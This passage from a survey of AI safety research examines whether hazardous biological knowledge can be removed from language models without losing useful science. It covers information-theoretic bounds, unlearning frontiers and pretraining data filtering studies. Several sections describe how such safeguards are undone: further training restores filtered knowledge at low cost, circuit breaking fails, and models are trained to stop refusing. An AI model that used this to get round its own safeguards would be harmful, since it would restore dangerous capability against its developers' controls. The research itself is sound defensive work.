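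To show how a provider could enforce a limit, they adapt *randomised response*, a method for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The user receives the model's real response with probability t and a blank otherwise. The provider sets t to the limit, δ, divided by the leakage of the most revealing response, capped at 1. Because a blank has no leakage and no use, leakage and average usefulness both shrink in proportion to t. If the most revealing response would leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits per response, then t is 5%, and a benign user gets a real answer to one request in 20. With a limit of 0.001 bits, that falls to one in 2,000.

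These figures are for one crude mechanism, essentially the coin toss that gives the funnel's upper limit. It blanks out responses to harmless prompts as often as responses to dangerous ones. A more selective mechanism could do better, so showing that some loss is unavoidable requires a bound that covers every mechanism.

### What a benign user can still learn

Glukhov and colleagues prove such a bound. Let B be the answer to a benign user's question and Z the response to a single prompt. If the provider keeps dangerous leakage to δ, then

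I(B;Z) ≤ δ + min [ H(B|A) + I_h(A;Z) ]

where the minimum runs over all the malicious questions and prior beliefs the provider considers. The terms have the following meanings:

- I(B;Z) is what the benign user learns from the response.
- δ is the dangerous leakage the provider permits, which may also be useful to a benign user.
- H(B|A) is the uncertainty about the benign answer that would remain for someone who already knew the malicious one. It is large when the two questions have little to do with each other.
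- I_h(A;Z) is what the response reveals about the harmless answers to the malicious question.

Because of the minimum, one closely related malicious question is enough to restrict the benign user, however many unrelated ones there are.

Suppose that only a yes to A is dangerous in the earlier example of two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose answers agree 90% of the time. If δ is zero, the response cannot change the probability the user assigns to yes, so it cannot change the probability of no either, and I_h(A;Z) is zero. The benign user can then learn at most 0.469 bits of the 1 bit in B, as the funnel inequality implies.

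The bound is weaker when the malicious question has several harmless answers. In the four-answer example, I_h(A;Z) can reach 1.19 bits. That is more than the whole content of a yes-or-no benign question, so the bound rules nothing out. I_h(A;Z) also depends on the responses, so a provider can't calculate the bound without first specifying the mechanism.

Glukhov and colleagues adapted their bound from Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, which shows that the limit is exact when the benign data fully determine the secret, as in perfect concept erasure. The smallest possible loss at zero leakage is then H(A), the entropy of the secret. So if a hazardous fact follows entirely from benign science, hiding it completely removes at least as many bits of benign science as the fact contains, which may be few.

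### Unlearning a whole distribution

The bounds so far treat knowledge as answers to questions. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) instead treats it as a probability distribution over data, which is closer to how developers train models. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, under the title *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*.

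Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted data, p₂ the distribution to preserve, and p the distribution after editing. The edit achieves removal α with preservation loss ε if

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ ε

where KL(P‖Q) is the KL divergence that the first section wrote as D(P‖Q). Predicting with p instead of the true distribution then adds at least α to the log-loss on unwanted data and at most ε to the log-loss on preserved data. The developer wants a large α and a small ε.

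The removal guarantee is weaker for a predictor that learns answers from questions. Allouah and colleagues show that its extra log-loss on unwanted data is at least α minus the divergence between the questions in the unwanted data and those in the edited data. If the hazardous and edited data contained mostly different questions but paired any given question with the same answer, α could be large while the predictor still answered hazardous questions perfectly.

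They work out the exact tradeoff for Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, of the same width. The KL divergence between two such curves is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, so its square root behaves like a distance along a line. To achieve removal α, the developer must place p at least √α away from p₁. If p₂ is already that far away, the developer can choose p = p₂ and lose nothing. Otherwise p must lie beyond p₂, and the loss is the square of the overshoot:

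ε = (√α − √KL(p₁‖p₂))² for α ≥ KL(p₁‖p₂)

Suppose the developer wants α = 1. If KL(p₁‖p₂) is also 1, the loss is (1 − 1)² = 0. If the divergence is only 0.04, the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The table adds two more cases and shows how often an ideal observer could correctly tell whether a single sample came from the unwanted or the preserved data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| KL(p₁‖p₂) | Observer's accuracy | Loss ε at α = 1 |
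|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 56% | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 0.81 |

A given level of removal causes a greater loss of useful capability when the two kinds of data are more alike. But the loss grows slowly at first as removal increases. If KL(p₁‖p₂) is 2, a developer who tolerates a loss of 0.1 can raise removal from 2 to about 3.

### Statistical tests and language-model representations

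*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) replaces KL divergence with a statistical test in which an observer tries to tell the edited data from the unwanted data. The lowest miss rate achievable at each false-alarm rate measures how hard this is. Removal α means the task is at least as easy as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are α standard deviations apart. Preservation loss ε means telling the edited data from the preserved data is no easier than telling apart two such curves with centres ε standard deviations apart.

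For Gaussians, the frontier is a straight line, α = Δ + ε, where Δ is the gap between the unwanted and the preserved data. This is the same tradeoff as before in different units, because the KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared gap. Pandey and Kulkarni also derive tradeoffs for other families, including Poisson distributions, which describe counts such as how often a word occurs in a text.

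The criterion limits how much the average of any bounded score can change on the preserved data. On the unwanted data, it guarantees only that the average of some score changes, and that score need not reflect hazardous ability.

Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, drop the assumption that the data follow a known family. They train a classifier on language-model representations to distinguish unwanted texts from texts to keep, then delete the unwanted texts it identifies most confidently. They prove that, for a fixed number of deletions, the ideal version of this rule gives both the largest removal and the smallest preservation loss. A developer choosing which unwanted texts to delete therefore doesn't have to sacrifice one aim for the other.

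Mohanty and colleagues tested the method with small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on toxic comments and newsgroup topics. They compared a model trained on all the texts with one trained only on the texts to keep. For Qwen on newsgroup topics, deleting 24% of the unwanted texts and retraining closed half the gap between the two models' performance on the unwanted texts. Random deletion had to remove 62% to do the same. The two groups of newsgroup texts may be much easier to separate than hazardous and benign biology. Mohanty and colleagues also treated the model trained only on the texts to keep as the ideal, so their experiments could not measure how much useful capability is lost by removing more knowledge than that model lacks.

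### The model trained only on benign data

A perfect model of the benign data alone has p = p₂, so its preservation loss is zero and its removal is KL(p₁‖p₂). On the Gaussian frontier, removal up to that level therefore causes no preservation loss. The earlier example has a loss of 0.64 because the developer demands a removal of 1, while the benign-only model reaches just 0.04. The developer wants a model that predicts hazardous text much worse than one trained without any.

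The funnel inequality has the same threshold. A model that contains all the information in B and nothing else leaks I(A;B) bits about A, and the inequality guarantees a loss only if the developer allows less leakage than that. The bound of Glukhov and colleagues has an extra term that only loosens the bound, so it can't guarantee a loss when the allowed leakage is above this threshold either.

None of these theorems proves that a developer must lose useful capability to get a model no more dangerous than one that learned only benign material. Under the funnel inequality, loss becomes unavoidable when the developer wants the model to know even less about the hazard than that. Whether the developer needs to go that far depends on how much hazardous knowledge a model can infer from the remaining facts. The case for unavoidable loss is therefore strongest for hazards that follow from ordinary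 science, and weakest for details that nobody could work out from it.

Even matching the benign-only model may mean losing some useful capability in practice. Allouah and colleagues deleted profane comments from the training data of a toxicity classifier. Its performance on other comments barely changed until they had deleted 60% of the profane ones, then declined, and dropped sharply when they deleted them all. The frontier predicts no loss on the preserved data at that point, although they present the drop as confirming it. They also suggest, more plausibly, that profane comments help a classifier learn what toxicity is. In another test, deleting pictures of cats left an image classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes at about 82%. In these tests, removal hurt performance on the task the developer wanted to preserve only when the unwanted data helped with that task.

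The frontier also assumes that the developer knows both distributions exactly. With a finite sample, Pandey and Kulkarni can guarantee removal of only Δ − ε, where ε stays above zero even after the developer deletes every unwanted sample. By their formula, ε is about 0.03 standard deviations for data with 1,000 dimensions and a million benign samples. They call this shortfall an information-computation gap, though here it comes from limited data rather than computing power.

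A more basic difficulty is that the developer must first decide which data belong to p₁ and which to p₂. A paper on viral vectors may contain both hazardous and medical knowledge. If the developer classes it as hazardous and deletes it, the removal can appear to lose nothing useful even when medical knowledge is lost, because ε measures the loss only on data that the developer classed as benign.

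### How much depends on the Gaussian assumption

The Gaussian frontier requires the edited data to follow a bell curve of the same width as the others, so the developer can only shift the whole curve. Without that restriction, the predicted loss can almost disappear. Suppose KL(p₁‖p₂) is 0.04 again, and a phrase appears in one in 200 hazardous texts but only one in 100,000 benign ones. A model could copy p₂ except that it lowers the log-probability of texts with this phrase by 192 (in natural-log units), which makes them practically impossible. It would then reach α = 1 with a loss of about 0.002 instead of 0.64.

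That model has unlearned one phrase and may retain all the other hazardous knowledge that a benign-only model has. The example shows that the Gaussian formula is not a general lower limit on loss, and that a high α does not prove a model is safe. A model with a high α may also give consistently wrong answers rather than lack the knowledge. A user who notices the pattern can still learn from it, as with the multiple-choice model that reliably avoids the right answer.

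Some researchers call a loss of capability unavoidable in a narrower sense. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) study a single small change to a model's weights. They compare the direction that would raise the loss fastest on the forget set with the direction that would raise it fastest on the retain set. If the developer wants half the forgetting that a step of that size could achieve, harm to the retain set is unavoidable only if the angle between the two directions is less than 30 degrees. For a tenth, the angle must be below about 6 degrees. This condition depends on the model and can change from one step to the next, so it doesn't show what another model or training method could achieve. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit for image generators from the overlap between concepts in a model's activations,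 and the same caution applies to that limit.

The funnel inequality holds without the Gaussian assumption or any particular model, but its practical importance depends on the assumption that benign users and attackers receive the same release. A provider that could reliably tell them apart could give benign users all of B and attackers nothing.

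## The case that hazardous knowledge can be left out at little cost

The funnel inequality depends on the overlap between hazardous and benign knowledge but does not determine its size. Researchers who favour data filtering think the overlap is small. In their view, the facts that would help someone build a biological weapon are a small part of biology, so a model can learn the subject to college level without them.

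*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that even a fully jailbroken model gives an attacker little help if it never learned the dangerous facts. In the paper of the same name, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain why they expect filtering to work for such facts. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and some of the resulting models were easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, so removing some of the text doesn't prevent these tendencies. They think a model learns precise scientific and engineering facts from only a small subset of its documents, in which case deleting that subset would remove the knowledge.

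### How a filter limits leakage

Filtering lowers the ceiling that the data-processing inequality puts on leakage. Let D be all the text a developer has collected, F the text left after filtering, and Z the model trained on F. With no other source of information about the hazardous facts A,

I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;F) ≤ I(A;D)

A perfect filter would delete all the hazardous text and nothing else. Training on the rest would produce the benign-only model, which leaks only what benign text implies about A. The case for filtering therefore holds only if benign text implies little about the hazard and real filters are close to perfect.

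A filter's *recall* is the share of hazardous documents that it deletes, and its *precision* is the share of deleted documents that are hazardous. Low recall leaves more information about A in F, while low precision wastes benign text. A classifier usually gives each document a score, and the developer deletes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so the threshold sets the balance between leakage and usefulness.

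Filtering works best on hazardous facts that few training documents contain. Suppose a filter has 98% recall and misses documents independently of each other. A hazardous fact that appears in one document has a 2% chance of surviving. If it appears in 10 documents, the chance that at least one copy survives is 18%, and with 100 documents it is 87%. These figures probably overstate the risk that the model learns the fact, because it may need to read a fact several times before learning it. Repetition also protects benign knowledge. A basic fact about cells appears in so many documents that the model will learn it even if the filter deletes many of them by mistake.

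### Filtering documents about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion contained many more scientific papers and practice questions, partly so that the unfiltered model would do well enough on WMDP biology for any loss from filtering to show.

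Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist contains 6,178 technical terms that another language model extracted from the papers in the WMDP biology forget set. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second stage.
2. A small text classifier scores the document, and the filter deletes it if the score exceeds a threshold.

The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.36% in the last part. The "strong" filter deleted all of them without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same in the first part, but used the classifier in the last part and deleted only 4.96% of documents there. A third version used the classifier throughout. It required the most computing power of the three, but added less than 1% to the amount used for training.

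WMDP is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the biology questions. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others and guessing still yields 25%.

| Filter | WMDP biology without shortcut questions (%) | WMDP biology with answers rated separately (%) | MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
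|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When the models rated answers separately, the filtered ones scored about as well as guessing. On the other version of the test, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. By the same conversion as before, the guaranteed information per question fell from 0.11 to 0.03 bits. Extra practice on multiple-choice tests raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models equally, by about two points, so unfamiliarity with such tests doesn't explain the gap between the models.

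The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Deleting virology papers probably did not cause that gain, so differences of several points between these models may reflect chance or a changed mix of training text.

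O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens, which changed the mix of training data. In the last part of training, they replaced what the weak filter removed with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. The filtered model therefore trained on extra harmless science, which may have made up for some of what it lost. Developers can do the same in practice, so this doesn't invalidate the result, but the experiment measures the combined effect of filtering and replacement.

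The blocklist was a crude filter. On a test set that included web documents, its recall was 98% and its precision 44%. Its precision on the training text was probably much lower, because hazardous documents are rarer there. When the team set the classifier's threshold at 50% probability, the two-stage filter deleted 0.94% of documents in the first part of training. If that is roughly the true share of hazardous documents, about eight of every nine documents the blocklist deleted were harmless.

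EleutherAI was surprised that deleting so much harmless text had so little effect, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. This is probably the study's best support for the thin-slice view. The hazardous documents seem to be around 1% of the text, and removing many harmless ones with them did the model little harm. But 1% of this collection is still about four million documents, and a filter with 98% recall would miss roughly 77,000 of them.

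O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further, as someone who had downloaded them could, on about 300 million tokens of papers from the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models' WMDP scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Models protected only by circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, soon scored as high as the unfiltered model. Further training on Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

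Co-author Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford news release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes too far, because the scores rose. EleutherAI calls the models resistant rather than robust and expects that enough good data would restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting this data may be an attacker's main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create.

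Filtering removed facts from the models, but they could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. The team had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find a document can also read it without the model's help. This is reasonable for a single abstract, but less convincing for a model that can search for many papers and combine them into a plan that a novice could not work out.

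### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. They describe the models as medium-sized but don't give their exact size.

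Filtering cut accuracy on the harmful questions, which came from WMDP, from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Anthropic reports this as a 33% relative reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filter removed 2.9 of them. The guaranteed information per question fell by more than half, from 0.027 to 0.012 bits, because information grows roughly with the square of the margin above chance when accuracy is close to chance. By either measure, the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to remove.

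Tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and benign chemistry and biology showed no significant drop at the chosen threshold. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in benign chemistry and biology, as expected if hazardous knowledge overlaps with neighbouring science. Their results therefore show part of a tradeoff, in which filtering appears to leave benign abilities intact up to a point and then removes useful scientific knowledge.

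Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that scores well doesn't always make a good filter. They compared classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions for spotting harmful text, had an F1 of 0.96, against 0.94 for a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Yet a two-step filter that combined the two slightly increased accuracy on the harmful questions compared with no filtering, while the smaller model alone reduced it. They suspect that the documents used to test the classifiers, which language models had written, differed too much from real training text. The 98% recall of the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist may not carry over to the open web either, since hazardous facts also appear in forum posts and lecture notes, which are written very differently from scientific papers.

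### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must delete a whole paper to remove one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this by filtering individual tokens. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of the neighbouring field of biology.

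They trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not. It uses the words on both sides of the token, because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. They then tried two kinds of filtering. In *loss masking*, the model reads medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, each medical token is also replaced with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Loss masking gives a weaker information-theoretic guarantee, since medical words can still influence how the model learns to predict the words that follow.

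Removal caused what Rathi and Radford call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in the largest model, which predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Ratios of computing power can exaggerate a difference, because log-loss falls slowly as computing power rises. If ten times the computing power lowered the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50% higher. But other tests confirm that the effect is substantial. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions to be at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

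Token filtering slightly reduced performance on the biology questions in MMLU and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate experiment with models of 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the classifier's threshold so that it filtered between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering harmed biology prediction less than document filtering. More aggressive filtering harmed both medical and biology prediction more.

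When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels used for filtering, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They suggest that a developer with a poor classifier choose a threshold with very high recall and train a larger model, which can learn the benign subjects from the remaining text. This remedy relies on benign knowledge being more plentiful than hazardous knowledge, and it requires more computing power.

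Medical performance was also harder to restore in the filtered models than in models treated with RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues. In the largest model, restoring it took 13 times as much further training text after token removal as after RMU. Filtering out medical knowledge also did not make the models harder to control. After training to refuse health questions, the model with tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model.

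Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for weapons knowledge because it is a whole field, while weapons knowledge is a small part of one. The experiment shows that a filter can separate two large neighbouring subjects with little loss of other capabilities, but not that it can separate a dangerous use of viral vectors from a medical one when the same sentences describe both. Rathi and Radford write that filtering is hard to get right for information with both kinds of use.

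### Filtering viral proteins

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. It trains by filling in hidden amino acids, and scientists use it to predict how mutations change a protein. Such a model could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its academic partners tested data filtering for these models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens.

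The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the database. In models with 650 million parameters, the broad filter raised the log-loss on viral proteins by 0.161 natural-log units per amino acid and the narrow one raised it by 0.102. The narrow filter thus had nearly two-thirds of the broad filter's effect while removing about one-fortieth as many proteins. This fits the idea that a small part of the data contains much of the knowledge.

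Filtering viral proteins out of the training data mainly affected the models' performance on viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, it changed the log-loss by at most 0.008 units at any model size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

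But the effect varied across virus families. Among families with enough test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to viral prediction in the largest model. Filtering hardly affected predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza. This filter would therefore do little for a developer worried about pandemic influenza, even though average performance on viruses fell substantially.

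Further training on the removed proteins restored most of what the models had lost. Recovery cost more for larger models, so it may become expensive for models much larger than those tested. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it took $47 to $79 of computing time for the largest model. They also estimate that one of the further training runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about $50. Both figures exclude the cost of finding suitable data, which is low for viral proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

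When Maiwald and colleagues further trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. Non-viral data evidently contains some information about viruses, as expected if the two subjects overlap, but it didn't fully replace the missing data.

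The evidence is less favourable for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. Scale AI, a data company, and its academic partners found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

### Larger models and harder tests

Every model of known size in these studies is small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology, whereas the open models that Meta tested scored between 78% and 86%. So far, filtering has worked better in larger models. Maiwald's group and Rathi and Radford both found that it did more damage to the target knowledge as model size increased. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that slip through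 a filter.

Multiple-choice scores are also an uncertain measure of what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false text about biological threats, and this often raised their scores. They suspect that familiarity with biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the answers. Some of the filtered models' remaining accuracy may therefore come from good guessing rather than hazardous knowledge, in which case filtering worked better than the scores indicate. But a low score doesn't prove that a model would be useless in a laboratory, especially with a search tool. Similarly, a model could answer college biology questions well and still have become worse at helping a scientist design a viral vector for gene therapy.

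OpenAI's results were less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) examined the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had filtered the model's training text for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, the researchers trained both this model and OpenAI's o4-mini, whose data had not been halved, to stop refusing requests, and then compared them. The two models performed similarly on both general and biology tests, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

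This result doesn't contradict the other studies, because the comparison mainly tested reducing biology data rather than removing it. Halving the text removes little of the information in it. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer deletes half of all documents at random, at least one copy survives 99.9% of the time. The two models also differed in other ways, whereas the studies that trained models from scratch changed only the data. OpenAI's result does show that a moderate cut in biology text doesn't make a capable model ignorant of biology. Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that if halving the data made little difference, an attacker who trains the model on more biology text may not gain much either.

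None of the studies filtered text about cyberattacks. The thin-slice argument looks weaker for that subject, because a programmer who fixes a security flaw needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

### Whether "no measurable loss" contradicts a lower bound

Several of these studies found no measurable loss of benign knowledge. The funnel inequality is a theorem, so it still holds. At most, these results suggest that the loss it requires is small at the leakage that remained. Each study tested one method, so its result is only a rough upper bound on the smallest possible loss at that level of leakage. None of the studies reached zero leakage across all its tests, so none shows how much benign knowledge would be lost with perfect erasure.

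The loss guaranteed by the inequality may also be far too small for any benchmark to detect. It can't exceed the size of the hazardous knowledge, so if the hazardous facts amount to 1,000 bits and the benign field to a million, the guaranteed loss is at most 0.1% of the field. People who think a loss is unavoidable and people who think it is negligible would then both expect a benchmark to show no change. They would disagree only if the hazardous knowledge overlapped with a large part of the benign field, or if removing it in practice also removed far more benign knowledge than the theoretical minimum.

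A loss is also harder to detect in models this weak. A model that scores 45% on MMLU may already have larger gaps in its benign knowledge than the inequality requires, so the same filter could keep a more capable model from learning things that this one would not have learned even without the filter.

Statistical noise also limits what these tests can detect. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is 2.5 points, so a test of this size could easily miss a loss of three points. Failing to find a significant difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is small. Maiwald and colleagues provided the stronger kind of evidence for non-viral proteins. They tested whether the change in log-loss was within 0.02 units of zero, and the data strongly supported this. But they averaged over a random sample of 3,000 proteins, which could hide a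 larger loss among the few that most resemble viral ones.

The choice of subjects to test matters even more. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of benign biology because these subjects overlap so much with WMDP. Rathi and Radford counted both as part of the medicine to be removed. Each choice makes sense for measuring whether a filter removes what it is meant to remove. But a test of benign knowledge that leaves out virology can't detect a loss there, which is where filtering would most likely cause one and where Li and colleagues saw a steep drop after unlearning.

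## The case that mutual information is the wrong measure

A proof that removing hazardous knowledge also removes some benign knowledge has little practical value if the loss is too small for any benchmark to detect. A more basic objection is that mutual information doesn't measure how much easier a model makes it to cause harm, which is what matters. Researchers in privacy and cryptography have proposed several other measures. All of them change what counts as leakage, and some also change how much benign knowledge the developer must give up.

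### Rare but complete disclosures

Mutual information is an average, so a rare disclosure barely affects it. Suppose a hazardous answer A has 1,024 equally likely values, or 10 bits. One model prints the whole answer in one response out of 1,000 and otherwise reveals nothing. A second model always reveals one bit of it. The first model leaks 0.01 bits per response on average, and the second leaks 1 bit. But if a million people ask once each, the first model will give about 1,000 of them the complete answer.

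Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, proposed a different measure, *maximal leakage*. They assume that an attacker wants to guess something that depends on A, and that the developer doesn't know what. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can multiply the chance of a correct guess, whatever the attacker wants to guess. It has a simple formula:

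L(A→Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_a P(z|a)

Maximal leakage depends on the sum, over all outputs z, of the highest probability that any value of A gives z. One bit of maximal leakage at most doubles the chance of a correct guess.

This is still an average over outputs, because Issa and colleagues assume that the developer can tolerate a disclosure if it is improbable enough. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) instead computes leakage separately for each output, and *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) studies releases in which every possible output must stay below a limit. The three measures rank the two models differently:

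| Release | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) | Most revealing output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, once in 1,000 responses | 0.01 | 1.02 | 10 |
| One bit of the answer, every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximal leakage is about equal for the two because both roughly double the chance of guessing the whole answer. It also depends only on which answers the attacker considers possible, not on how likely each one seems, so the developer needs to assume less about the user. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be any number of times larger, so low mutual information doesn't guarantee low maximal leakage.

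Critics also complained that mutual information has no clear meaning for security. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) addressed this objection by deriving mutual information from how much an attacker gains by guessing better, which is also how maximal leakage is derived.

The objection about rare disclosures is much weaker when Z is the whole model instead of one response. Someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat the question, and after 5,000 attempts the chance of having seen the answer exceeds 99%. The weights of the model that rarely discloses therefore carry all 10 bits, and the mutual information includes them. Mutual information understates the danger mainly when a provider analyses one response at a time.

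### Information that no reader can extract

Suppose someone uses a 128-bit key to encrypt a recipe containing a million bits of information, then publishes the result. Trying every key would leave at most 2¹²⁸ possible recipes, so the mutual information between the recipe and the published text is at least 999,872 bits. Yet without the key, a reader with any realistic computer learns practically nothing about the recipe.

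Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to a reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader can use. The *usable information* in Z about A is

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z)

where H_V(A) is the lowest average log-loss that any method in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H_V(A|Z) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing Z. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

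In the earlier linear-probe example, a linear reader can extract no information about A from the representation, but can extract the full bit from its absolute value. The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information, because computation can create it. Similarly, running a language model can turn weights that nobody can read into a weapons recipe that anyone can read.

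Counting only the leakage a reader can use can remove the conflict between safety and usefulness. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Suppose the benign answer B is the product and the hazardous answer A is the pair of primes. B determines A, so by the funnel inequality, a model that has zero mutual information with A must lack at least H(A) bits about B. But if no reader can factor the product, the developer can publish B in full with almost no usable leakage.

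The weak point is the choice of V. Cryptographers rely on problems that have resisted decades of attempts to solve them, but nobody has shown that working out a weapon from benign biology is comparably hard. A reader with a better AI system has a larger V, so a guarantee against today's readers may not last, and a developer cannot recall downloaded weights if it fails.

Usable information is at least easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that samples give reliable estimates of usable information if V is simple enough. Probes and benchmarks already measure something like usable information, since they test what one kind of reader can get from a model. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a lot of information but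 little that a given reader can use.

### Unlearning as a cryptographic game

Limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't always make removal easier. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) define *computational unlearning* through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a training set and receives a model trained on it.
2. The attacker picks the examples to forget.
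3. The developer unlearns them, and also trains a control model from scratch without them.
4. The attacker sees both models in random order and guesses which is which.

The method succeeds if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance.

All four unlearning methods that Brimhall and colleagues tested on small image classifiers failed. The attacker won more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class of images. Several methods forgot too much, so that the unlearned model showed fewer signs of having been trained on the images than a model that never was. Brimhall and colleagues also prove that a method without randomness must fail if training is random, because the attacker can run the method on the original model and look for an exact match.

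*Differential privacy* uses random noise to limit how much any one training example can affect the results. A developer could skip unlearning and pass by adding enough noise to every answer to make the original model look like the control, but this would make the model useless. The attacker may ask to forget the entire training set, and the noisy model would then have to be indistinguishable from an untrained one. This proof puts no fixed limit on the number of questions, and it covers only noise added to the answers, not noise added during training.

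The game is better suited to privacy than to removing hazardous knowledge. A model that knew less about weapons than the control, which is trained without the forget set, would fail the game, even though the developer would prefer that model. Brimhall and colleagues also note that a model may infer a concept without explicit training data, so the control could still be dangerous.

### Crucial steps and practical skill

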